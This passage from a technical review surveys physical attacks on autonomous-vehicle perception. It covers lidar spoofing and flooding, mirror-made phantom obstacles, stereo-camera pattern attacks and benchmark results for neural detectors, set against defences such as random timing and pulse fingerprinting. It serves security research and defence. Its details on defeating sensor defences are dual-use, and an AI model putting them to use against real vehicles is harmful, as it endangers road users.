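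Both protections hide information that an attacker needs to put a point in a particular place. Flooding the sensor with false pulses requires much less information, and it can hide a real car but can't create a fake one. If the pulses arrive constantly, some will arrive during every measurement, whenever it begins, and the lidar will record a wrong distance. When Sato and colleagues did this to the Horizon, it recorded randomly scattered points instead of the shape of their laboratory.

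Fingerprinting works better against flooding than random timing because it rejects most of the false pulses and keeps most of the real echoes. Sato and colleagues simulated a car running Apollo 7.0 that approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The car never hit the vehicle with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, but with the Helios, which uses random timing, it hit the vehicle in all ten runs if flooding began at 17 metres or more.

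### Scattered cars and thinned-out cars

Sato and colleagues tested how well this protection stops injection attacks when the detector tolerates errors in the injected points. They placed a simulated car 0 to 14 metres ahead in scans based on KITTI, applied the errors they had measured, and ran five detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object that overlapped the simulated car.

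The fake car appeared in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but random timing reduced the average across the five detectors to between 16% and 34%. All five had been trained on KITTI, and the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of network. The table gives the results for PointPillars when trained on each of five datasets.

| Training data | Success without random timing | Average success with it |
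|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could report a car from as few as ten points, which probably explains why scattering the points hardly helped. In the most extreme setting, the errors ranged up to 191 metres either way. If 2,000 points were spread evenly over that range, about 20 would still land within a given 4-metre stretch by chance, about twice that minimum. The lenient scoring may also have counted some boxes that overlapped the intended car by accident.

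The tests probably exaggerate the scatter, too. Sato and colleagues list a timing spread of 5 nanoseconds for the Helios, which moves a point by 75 centimetres (d = ct / 2), but the tests used 1.5 metres. The figures for the other lidars look doubled in the same way. Half the scatter would still be many metres for most of them, but the Helios's real protection could be noticeably weaker than in the tests.

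Fingerprinting did much less against fake cars. Sato and colleagues modelled it by keeping a random selection of the fake car's points and deleting the rest. With 100 points left, about what the XT32 let through, the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. It dropped substantially only with ten points left, and not for every detector. This fits a 2020 finding by Sun and colleagues that copies of partly hidden cars, containing about 60 points, fooled detectors.

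The same tolerance for sparse cars also makes a detector harder to trick into missing real ones. The XT32's fingerprint cut the success rate of removal attacks by 63% on average. The versions of PointPillars that were easiest to fool with fake cars were also among the hardest to make miss a real one. Choosing training data to prevent phantom braking may therefore make collisions easier to cause, which seems a bad trade.

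A more elaborate fingerprint would let fewer false points through, but each additional pulse has a price. Eye-safety rules limit the total light, so N pulses get 1/N of the power each, and the lidar's range shrinks by roughly:

new range = old range / √N

For example, four pulses per measurement would halve the range from 120 metres to 60. Random timing doesn't reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues strongly recommend it as highly cost-effective. Earlier papers had discussed it as a possible defence but hadn't tested it in experiments.

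### Adding brightness to the fingerprint

In 2025 tests on moving vehicles, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues defeated a fingerprint that relied only on the gap between pulses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, October 2026) presents a lidar chip that also checks brightness.

For each measurement, the design calls for two pulses with a random gap Δt and a random ratio r between their brightnesses. The lidar accepts a returning pair only if

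|measured gap − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. The absolute brightness of an echo would be useless as a check, because it depends on the distance and the surface. The ratio survives the trip. If the pulses leave with brightnesses of 5 and 3 and a thousandth of the light comes back, they return as 0.005 and 0.003, and the ratio is still 5 to 3.

To illustrate the effect of the extra check, suppose a random false pair has a one-in-ten chance of matching the gap and, independently, a one-in-ten chance of matching the ratio. (Both figures are invented.) Out of 2,000 false pairs, 200 would pass a check of the gap alone and 20 would pass both checks. For the most tolerant detectors, 20 points may still be enough to cause a false detection.

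Nonaka and colleagues tested the fingerprint against a flooding attack meant to erase a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint, but 73% succeeded with it, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. When there was no attack, every measurement succeeded with or without the fingerprint.

This result is encouraging for a prototype, but preliminary. The researchers scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the brightness check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip didn't check pulses as they arrived. They worked indoors and tried only this one removal attack, so it is unknown how many false points an injection attack could get past the check. They also note that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence, since a relayed pulse can carry the right fingerprint.

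Another option is to examine the raw light signal before the lidar turns it into points. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) describe this as effective but hard to deploy, because commercial lidars rarely give access to the raw signal. Nonaka and colleagues add that such a detector can raise an alarm but can't recover a real echo that the attack has replaced. Nagata and colleagues' own defence doesn't need the raw signal. It compares the car's motion estimated from lidar data with the motion measured by its inertial sensors, and ignores the lidar when the two disagree. It detected attacks with over 90% accuracy, but it protects only the car's estimate of its own position and does nothing about fake objects.

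Lidars that emit continuous light of changing frequency instead of pulses can largely reject light from other sources. Nonaka and colleagues consider these lidars too expensive for much of the car market.

These defences may not stop electromagnetic interference, which can disturb parts of a lidar that never handle light. Jin and colleagues tested five models. Four used random timing, and three of those also used coded pulses. They made points disappear in all five, although only partly in the three with coded pulses. They suggest better shielding and filtering, and stricter testing standards.

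### When a search is still worth the trouble

An attacker in 2026 has little reason to optimise an attack on a VLP-16 and an ordinary lidar detector, because points recorded from a real car already have all the features the detector uses to recognise one. Researchers have changed their assumptions about attackers accordingly. *ATLAS*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can inject thousands of points per scan and who knows the lidar's published scan pattern but none of the detector's parameters.

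A search still helps an attacker with weak equipment. *Adversarial Obstacle Generation Against LiDAR* starts from a sparse simulated obstacle and moves each point along its beam to make the detector more confident. Guesmi and Shafique report that it fooled the detector PV-RCNN 89% of the time with 20 points, a third as many as Cao and colleagues had used. The search relies on points landing where it puts them, as the simulated points in this test did exactly. Random timing in the lidar would therefore undo much of the search's advantage.

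The other use of optimisation is against a detector that checks the lidar against something else, such as a camera. A perfect copy of a car may pass every test of density and shadow and still be missing from the camera image. Guesmi and Shafique describe an attack on AVOD, a network that combines camera and lidar, in which ordinary false points failed because the camera data corrected the error. The attackers then used a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines the best patterns found so far and needs only the network's outputs. With more than 30 points placed 4 metres ahead, the resulting patterns succeeded over 95% of the time on KITTI scans, although the camera images showed no car there. Injecting 6,000 points instead of 30 doesn't by itself overcome the camera check, so optimisation may still matter more here than in copying a car's shape.

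## 2025 to 2026: Tests on moving vehicles and complete driving systems

Most of the evidence on false lidar points before 2025 came from altered recordings, stationary sensors and simulators. To attack a moving car, an attacker also has to keep the laser aimed at the lidar and the false points in one place on the road, and the car's software has to act on those points. Researchers have now tested these steps separately. A person was driving in the fastest lidar tests, and vehicles driven by software went no faster than a bicycle.

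### A lidar approaching at 60 km/h

For a 2025 study, Sato and colleagues attacked a lidar on the roof of a moving car on a private test road. A person drove the car at 10 to 60 km/h, and the team attacked from up to 110 metres away with equipment beside the lane. They reported that no earlier laser attack had worked on a lidar approaching at more than 5 km/h.

At 60 km/h, a car covers 16.7 metres a second, so it takes 6.6 seconds to travel 110 metres and 0.6 seconds to travel each 10 metres. If the lidar makes ten scans a second, it completes 66 scans over the 110 metres, or 6 for every 10 metres.

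The main tests were removal attacks, meant to hide a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The researchers used one lidar with random timing, the Livox Horizon, and one with pulse fingerprinting, the AT128. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Time to reach them | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
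|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 3.6–4.2 s | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 3.0–3.6 s | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 2.4–3.0 s | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 1.8–2.4 s | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 1.2–1.8 s | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0.6–1.2 s | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | under 0.6 s | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The study's headline success rate of at least 96% is for the Horizon at distances of 20 to 70 metres. At 60 km/h, the car covers that range in 3 seconds, or about 30 scans. Sato and colleagues stop at 20 metres because they take that as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. They made four runs at each speed, so each 10-metre stretch contains only about 24 scans, and 96% probably means that the detector found the pedestrian in one of them. A tracker would not normally start a track from a single detection.

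The figures for the AT128 show a clear effect of the attack at 40 to 60 metres but no effect at 20 to 30 metres. Sato and colleagues report that the success rate falls to 50% at the shorter distance and attribute this to their equipment, which failed to respond to some scans. But the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of scans at that distance even without the attack.

The injection test at 60 km/h used a third lidar, the VLP-32c, whose timing is predictable. Sato and colleagues placed a false wall at a fixed position on the road and counted its points as the car approached. The last column converts the published angles into widths at the middle of each stretch, assuming the angles are horizontal.

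| Distance to false wall | Average false points | Angle | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 3.0 m |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 6.4 m |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 6.2 m |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.6 m |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 1.7 m |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 0.4 m |

The moving attack delivered at most about a tenth of the 9,711 false points that the same lidar model had recorded in the team's earlier stationary tests. This model's doubling of false points had ruined detailed shapes, but it does little harm to a flat wall.

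The wall was widest between 50 and 20 metres, a stretch the car covers in 1.8 seconds, or about 18 scans. Sato and colleagues infer that "hard braking is inevitable", but they report no detection rates for this test, and the human driver had no reason to brake. Still, a thousand points seem more than enough for most detectors at that distance, where a real car returns only a few hundred.

### Driving software in control

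Sato and colleagues then attacked a self-driving development vehicle called PIXKIT on a private road at night. The vehicle had a VLP-32c lidar and ran the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. They describe the test as the first laser attack on a vehicle controlled by driving software.

In the injection test, the vehicle accelerated to 15 km/h, the highest speed the site allowed. Without an attack, it kept driving. When the false wall appeared, the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there throughout the attack. The result resembles the "frozen" car that Cao and colleagues simulated in 2019, but this test used a real laser, lidar and brakes.

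In the removal test, the vehicle drove at 5 km/h towards an inflatable model of an SUV. It normally stopped seven metres short, but under attack it drove into the model.

The low speed helped the attacker by giving the software more chances to detect the wall. A lidar that makes ten scans a second completes about 24 scans in 10 metres at 15 km/h, compared with about six at 60 km/h. The low speed also made the stop much less dangerous. At 0.8 g, a car stops from 15 km/h in about 1.1 metres, compared with about 18 metres from 60 km/h. The test shows that such a stop can happen, but Sato and colleagues give no success rate or deceleration for the injection runs, so it doesn't show how reliably or abruptly the car stops.

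The choice of detector matters even more. Autoware.ai used Euclidean clustering, which groups points that lie close together and treats each group as an object. It does not use a neural network trained to recognise cars, so it will report a dense enough cluster of false points as an object. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a neural detector would have reported the wall. It also does not show what a commercial robotaxi would do, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Before publication, the researchers informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving cars, and one car maker asked for more time to investigate.

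Besides better-protected lidars, they recommend software that detects when a sensor has become unreliable. The car could simply slow down in response. That makes sense against removal attacks, which leave an unusual scatter of points, but slowing down for a convincing fake object may be what the attacker wants.

### Obstacles made by mirrors

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) reports vehicle tests that included a neural detector. The researchers created fake objects with ordinary mirrors, which send out no signal of their own.

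A lidar assumes that light travels straight out and straight back. If a pulse hits a mirror, it may continue to some other surface and return by the same route. The recorded distance is then:

d = d₁ + d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the other surface. The lidar places the point at distance d in the direction it fired. With a mirror 6 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, it records a point 10 metres away, behind the mirror, where the road may be empty. Random timing and fingerprints can't filter out this echo, because it comes from the lidar's own pulse.

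The test vehicle was a Kia Soul with a 128-line lidar, running Autoware and the neural detector CenterPoint. It drove at 8 km/h in a closed car park with a safety driver on board. The mirrors caused false detections without any search for an adversarial pattern. With the smallest mirrors, the detector reported an "unknown" object. With larger mirrors, it reported a car, with 65% and then 74% confidence.

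When the software was driving, it made an obstacle stop in every successful attack. Depending on the mirror's angle, the fake object appeared before the turn, during it or only a few metres ahead. In one case the software stopped fully for an object it had labelled "unknown", so an attacker may not need to make it detect a "car". Yahia and colleagues don't say what share of the attempts succeeded. These stops happened at 8 km/h and, like those in Sato and colleagues' tests, provide little evidence of how dangerous braking would be at normal speed.

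To study collisions, the researchers moved to CARLA, a driving simulator. They first fitted formulas to their outdoor measurements. The chance that a fake object appears in a scan, for example, is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d − d_min))) × 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − d_max)))

In this formula, d is the distance to the mirror. The first factor rises from 0 to 1 around d_min and the second falls from 1 to 0 around d_max, so the false object appears mainly between those distances. The constant k sets how sharply the chance of the false object appearing changes near each limit. With invented values of 5 and 12 metres for the limits and 2 for k, the chance is about 50% at 5 metres and more than 99% at 8 metres. Other formulas give the position and number of the false points. The researchers modelled what physics allows, as in the 2019 laser attack, but they used the model to reproduce the effect in a simulator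 rather than to search for a pattern.

In the simulation, a car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. The same happened with about 200, 55 and 25 false points. The braking, at around 0.7 g, is plausible, whereas the 2019 simulation required 1.2 g. The collision depends heavily on how the following car was simulated, and a driver who was further back or more attentive would have avoided it. If both cars brake equally hard and the second reacts a second later, it needs a gap of at least 7 metres at that speed.

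Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It measured the same temperature where the lidar had detected a car as on the ground around it, which showed that the detection was false. An ordinary camera could also help, since it would show no car there. The researchers caution that thermal cameras have low resolution and work less well when everything is equally warm.

### Half a second in front of a stereo camera

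Some cars measure distance with a stereo camera, two cameras side by side. Software finds the same spot in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance follows from:

Z = f × B / s

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 8.4 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the software matches the wrong spot and measures 12.4 pixels, the object appears to be 6.8 metres away.

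*DoubleStar* (2021) had already exploited such wrong matches. The software treated two bright spots of light, one in each image, as one object because they looked similar, and it reported a nearby obstacle.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) distorted the depth estimates of stereo cameras using simple repeating patterns, without adversarial machine learning. Repetition generally makes stereo matching difficult because many places look alike, but they trace the weakness more specifically to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, the patterns made real obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

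In a real driving setting, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The researchers demonstrated the attack at higher speeds only in the CARLA simulator, up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second. Half a second is long enough for a system to start tracking an object under the rule that Jia and colleagues cited.

The attack changes the apparent distance of a real obstacle rather than creating a car on an empty road. The effect on the planner may be similar, because an object that is 20 metres away but appears to be 8 metres away can seem to require an immediate stop.

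The finding that simple patterns are enough seems to conflict with *DepthVanish*, by Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025). Repeating a texture had fooled stereo systems in digital tests but worked poorly with physical objects, so they optimised the spacing of the pattern instead. They wanted to make an object disappear from the depth estimate, which may be harder than shifting its distance for half a second. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't settle how much an attacker gains from optimisation against stereo cameras in general.

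### How long a fake object has to last

Many cars have simple controllers that can brake without waiting for a full planning decision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested two of them in simulation: automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers inserted errors directly into the list of detected objects, without simulating the attack that might cause them.

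The emergency brake activated when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. This time is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car approaches it. At 100 km/h, the car would brake for a stationary object less than about 33 metres away.

A fake obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In 72.6% of those cases it had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds of driving time just after the false braking. Deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false braking events, against 4.8% in normal runs, according to the paper. (Elsewhere it gives 6.0 m/s² as the highest deceleration in normal runs, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

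Ganiuly and colleagues chose how long and how often the fake obstacles appeared, so the 41.8% describes how these controllers respond to such errors and can't be used to estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

Their simplest remedy was to require an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking. This cut false braking by 63.7%, about as expected if nearly three quarters of the fake objects lasted fewer than three frames. It should be less effective against an attacker who can keep a fake object in view. A pattern that creates a fake object in 75% of scans, independently each time, does so three times in a row after about 5.5 scans on average, or roughly half a second.

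Waiting also delays the car's response to real objects. At ten frames a second, two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. In the simulations, missing a real object was more dangerous than detecting a false one. When the car ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision. A rule that slowed the car when detections became unstable cut this to 9.4%.

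### Cars that remember signs

A three-frame rule makes the software slower to accept a new object. Many commercial traffic-sign systems, by contrast, seem to keep a sign registered after detecting it only briefly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) discovered this while testing four recent car models from popular brands at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park.

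The researchers tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars with three published methods, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers from 2018. They made the patterns without using knowledge of the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of method, network, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

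Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One used the 2018 stickers, which had fooled an unfamiliar network in only 18.9% of frames in their original outdoor test. So a success rate measured on a research network can be far higher or lower than the rate on a commercial car, depending on the car.

To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign and its position stored. A tracker normally drops an object after about three seconds.

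This affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose the car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability p each time:

- hiding a real sign throughout: pⁿ
- creating a fake sign at least once: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, an attack that hides the sign with 80% success per chance keeps it hidden throughout only 11% of the time. An attack that creates a fake sign has to succeed only once, so a 20% success rate per chance is enough to create one 89% of the time. These figures are simplified, because neighbouring frames aren't really independent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the car's memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell to 6.6% or less, from reported rates of between about 50% and 90%.

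Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. The attacks' poor transfer from research networks to commercial ones probably matters at least as much. The slow speed may also have helped the cars. Approaching a sign from 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so a faster car has far fewer chances to identify the sign correctly.

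Wang and colleagues derived the advantage for fake signs mathematically and tested only hiding attacks on the cars. They judged success by what the car displayed to its driver, not by whether it braked.

### Which errors reach the brakes

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out in general when a sensor attack leads to harm. They used the 121 papers in their review to draw graphs that trace an error from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the vehicle's movement. Each link in a graph has a condition, so a false lidar detection, for instance, leads to braking only if the lidar dominates the sensor fusion and the object is close enough.

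They rate each error by several properties, three of which matter most for fake objects:

- Precision is how exactly the attacker can produce the intended error. Weather, aim and ignorance of the car's software all reduce it.
- Continuity is how steadily the error persists from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames can rate no higher than medium.
- Closeness is whether the object is near enough to the car to require an immediate response.

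A weakness in one module can make up for a weak attack. For example, a tracker can raise continuity from medium to high by bridging the frames in which the detector misses the fake object. The 2019 laser patterns worked in about three quarters of later scans, so under this scheme their continuity would be medium in the detector's output and possibly high once they have a track.

The graphs are based on expert judgement, not measurements. Two researchers drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 specialists to check graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect of correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty.

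Zhang and colleagues judge that placing a fake object less than 5 metres from the car remains difficult against modern lidar sensors and robust detectors. Nearby objects return dense points that are hard to imitate, and newer lidars disrupt the attacker's timing. The researchers therefore doubt that it is always practical to cause hard braking in the most direct way, by placing a fake obstacle just in front of the car.

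How much the difficulty at close range protects a car depends on the car's speed. At 60 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in 0.3 seconds, which is too little time to slow down much. At that speed, an obstacle 25 metres ahead already demands a hard stop. Sato and colleagues' false wall had the most points at that distance, although on a lidar without random timing. The difficulty at close range gives more protection to a slow or stationary car, such as one waiting at a traffic light.

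Zhang and colleagues propose another method, in which the fake object moves. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a fake car appears 30 metres ahead, 4 metres to the left of its path. If the fake car seems to drift to the right at 2 metres per second, the prediction module may calculate that the two will meet in two seconds. The planner then brakes for the predicted collision, and the attacker never has to place a point within 5 metres.

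This method requires steady control over many scans, because the fake car has to move sideways by 20 centimetres from one scan to the next. Zhang and colleagues think existing laser attacks can achieve this, but they didn't test it. Their experiments, on recorded nuScenes data, tested other errors. In one, changing a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history.

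Existing driving software could also block the moving fake car. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. On a marked road it relies mainly on the lanes, so it might expect the fake car to stay in its own lane. On most of the newer lidars that Sato and colleagues measured in 2023, random timing would scatter the fake car's points by metres, making a steady drift of 20 centimetres per scan very hard to produce.

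## 2026: Better detectors that accept more fake objects

The vehicle tests provide little evidence about the newest neural detectors. Sato and colleagues' self-driving vehicle grouped nearby points without a neural network, and most previous attack papers used early detectors such as PointPillars. In June 2026, Zhang, Panse and colleagues released *ATLAS*, a benchmark that inserts recorded cars into real driving sequences, and tested nine newer detectors on it. Detectors that were more accurate in ordinary traffic missed fewer real objects under a removal attack, but they also accepted more fake objects.

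### How ATLAS builds a fake car

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from Waymo's vehicles. The benchmark's software takes the lidar points of a recorded car, rotates them by up to 11 degrees either way, and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead and up to 3 metres to either side. This simulates the kind of replay the PLA-LiDAR team carried out with a laser. Each fake car has 100 to 1,000 points, depending on the difficulty level.

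The software then places the fake car on the road surface and applies ray casting, which follows each laser direction outwards from the sensor and keeps only what the lidar could record. A real van in front of the fake car would therefore hide it. A fake point also replaces the echo that the same pulse would have returned from farther away, whereas the 2019 model kept both.

Each attack lasts 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds at ten scans a second. In one mode, the fake car keeps a constant distance from the self-driving car, as if it were driving ahead at the same speed. In the other, it stands still on the road and is 15 to 20 metres away at the last scan. If the self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the stationary fake car first appears about 46 to 51 metres away. A planner has much more reason to brake for the stationary car than for the moving one.

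An attack succeeds if the detector draws a box whose overlap with the fake car's box is at least 0.7. The overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If a box has the right size but sits a distance s too near or too far, the overlap for a car 4.5 metres long is

(4.5 − s) / (4.5 + s)

This falls below 0.7 once s exceeds about 80 centimetres. A planner would still brake for a box a metre out of place, so the benchmark probably undercounts dangerous detections. In 2023, Sato and colleagues counted any box that overlapped the fake car, which may partly explain why their success rates of 80% to 100% were so much higher.

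### Results for nine detectors

CenterPoint, CenterFormer, DSVT and PHiM process a single lidar scan. LoGoNet combines lidar with camera images. CenterPoint-4F and MSF-4f use the last four scans, MSF-8f uses eight, and PTT combines the current scan with its detections from 32 frames.

The table shows results for the largest number of fake points and for a removal attack covering 60 degrees of the scan. Accuracy is the mean average precision under the weakest injection attack, which hardly lowers it.

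| Detector | Accuracy | Fake car driving ahead | Fake car standing still | Real object missed under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 68.3 | 23% | 33% | 74% |
| LoGoNet | 68.3 | 12% | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4F | 68.8 | 29% | 45% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 68.9 | 20% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 72.1 | 28% | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 74.2 | 39% | 54% | 54% |
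| MSF-4f | 74.6 | 35% | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 75.0 | 35% | 50% | 50% |

Attacks that used more points succeeded more often, with most of the gain between the lowest and middle levels. Averaged over the nine detectors, the success rate for a stationary fake car rose from 19% at the lowest level to 36% at the middle level and 41% at the highest. For a fake car driving ahead, it rose from 12% to 20% and then 26%.

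The stationary fakes may have done better partly because they start farther away, where a few hundred false points are a lot compared with the few that a real car returns. Detectors that merge several scans also correct for the self-driving car's own movement, so the points of a stationary fake collect in one place, while those of a moving fake spread out along the road.

A higher confidence threshold wouldn't remove all the false detections. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of them had a confidence above 0.7. PHiM was an exception when the fake car drove ahead, with most of its scores below 0.4.

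LoGoNet's camera images showed no fake car, but this made surprisingly little difference. LoGoNet accepted 37% of the stationary fakes, slightly more than PHiM and CenterFormer, which are about as accurate and use no camera. It did better against the fakes that drove ahead. LoGoNet uses the images to add information to the lidar data and has no step that rejects an object the camera doesn't show.

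### Accuracy, memory and the scoring rule

Zhang, Panse and colleagues report a negative correlation across the nine detectors, with an R² of 0.87. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.) This figure seems to relate injection success to removal success, because comparing each detector's average over six injection rates with its average over six removal rates gives an R² of 0.88. Accuracy predicts attack success somewhat less well, accounting for about 80% of the variation in average injection success and 65% of the variation in average removal success.

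The number of scans a detector uses seems to affect how many fakes it accepts, separately from its accuracy. CenterFormer and CenterPoint-4F are almost equally accurate, but across all the injection settings CenterFormer accepted 21% of the fakes and CenterPoint-4F accepted 27%. MSF-8f is slightly less accurate than MSF-4f but accepted more fakes.

The nine detectors are a small sample and are not independent. MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all use CenterPoint-4F as their first stage, so the four detectors that accepted the most fakes share a component.

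The scoring rule could also produce part of the trend. A more accurate detector tends to draw tighter boxes, presumably around fake cars as well as real ones, so more of its false detections would reach the required overlap of 0.7. MSF and PTT refine the boxes that CenterPoint-4F proposes, and both have higher attack success rates than CenterPoint-4F alone. Repeating the count with a looser overlap would show how much of the trend remains. Some of it probably would remain, because Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020 among versions of one detector that differed in accuracy.

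When a detector combines several scans, the newest one dominates its output, so the earlier scans may not stop it from accepting a car that appears suddenly. In one test that removed points from the scans, CenterPoint-4F missed about 47% of the targets when only the latest of its four scans was attacked, and about 90% when all four were. When the next scan was clean, the rate fell to about 15%, although the other three still had points missing. False detections also fade once an injection attack stops.

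ATLAS has no tracker or planner. Under the rule that Jia and colleagues cited, two detections in a row are enough to start a track. If detections were independent from scan to scan, this would take about 5 scans on average at a 54% success rate and about 13 at 32%, both well within the 3.2 seconds of an attack. In practice, some fake cars are probably detected in nearly every scan and others in almost none.

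The attacks are also simulated, and Zhang, Panse and colleagues leave tests with a real laser to future work. Many newer lidars use random timing, which would scatter the points of a replayed car. But the benchmark only replays recorded shapes, and an attacker who optimised the points for a particular detector might do better.

### Learning from pasted cars

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method called ground-truth sampling makes detectors more likely to accept fake objects. A scan may contain only a few cars, so developers cut the points of labelled objects out of some scans and paste them into others. This gives the network more examples and raises its accuracy in ordinary traffic. But a pasted car may stand where a van should hide it, or have road echoes behind it that a real car would have blocked. The network learns to report these cars anyway, and an injected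 copy of a recorded car looks much like them. Training may therefore partly explain why detectors ignore occlusion, as Sun and colleagues found in 2020.

The other explanation they considered was that memory lets a fake object in one scan influence later detections. To separate the two, they added a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking, or LOT, to PHiM, which processes a scan in slices as the lidar turns. LOT predicts which parts of the next slice should contain something:

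hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B(Xₖ)

forecast = C(hₖ) + D Xₖ

Xₖ is a map of the occupied cells in slice k, and h is a running summary of the slices so far. Training determines the values of A, B, C and D. LOT then averages the forecast and the lidar recording with equal weight, and filters out cells with low values before the detector looks for objects. For example, a cell that scores 0.9 in the recording and 0.1 in the forecast averages to 0.5.

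| Measure | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Real object missed, 60-degree removal | 86.8% | 82.3% |
| Fake car driving ahead, fewest points | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Fake car driving ahead, most points | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Fake car standing still, medium number of points | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Fake car standing still, most points | 31.7% | 32.3% |

Both versions had low accuracy because they were trained on only a twentieth of the Waymo data. LOT helped a little against removal but made injection slightly easier. Zhang, Panse and colleagues put the increase in the injection success rate at about 3 percentage points, but the average over all six injection settings is 2.4 points, and in one setting the rate fell.

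The paper argues that the pasted cars are the likelier cause of this increase, because LOT works within a single scan and memory of earlier scans can't explain it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the effect is small and the argument relies on ruling out another cause. A more direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted cars and compare how many fakes each version accepts.

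Changing how detectors are trained to fix this would probably make them less accurate. Developers paste cars into training scenes because it improves accuracy, and when Sun and colleagues retrained detectors on labelled fakes, the detectors became worse at finding hidden cars. Pasting objects only where the lidar could have seen them might reduce accuracy less, but it would not help detectors reject a dense fake car in a plausible place.

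### Models that drive directly from sensor data

End-to-end models don't have to produce a list of objects, so an attacker can optimise an image to change the driving directly instead of adding a false object to a list. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes a white-box attack on planners that turn camera images into a path. One version of its loss penalises forward speed in the planned path, so the attack searches for image changes that cause abrupt braking, whether or not they resemble an object.

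In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a fake stop sign in a picture of a red flower on pedestrians' clothing. They attacked Transfuser++, an end-to-end driving agent, in the CARLA simulator. They had no access to its network, so they optimised the picture on the detector YOLOv5. Much as Athalye and colleagues had done, they averaged over many street scenes and random changes in size, angle and position. A second term in the loss kept the picture close to the original flower.

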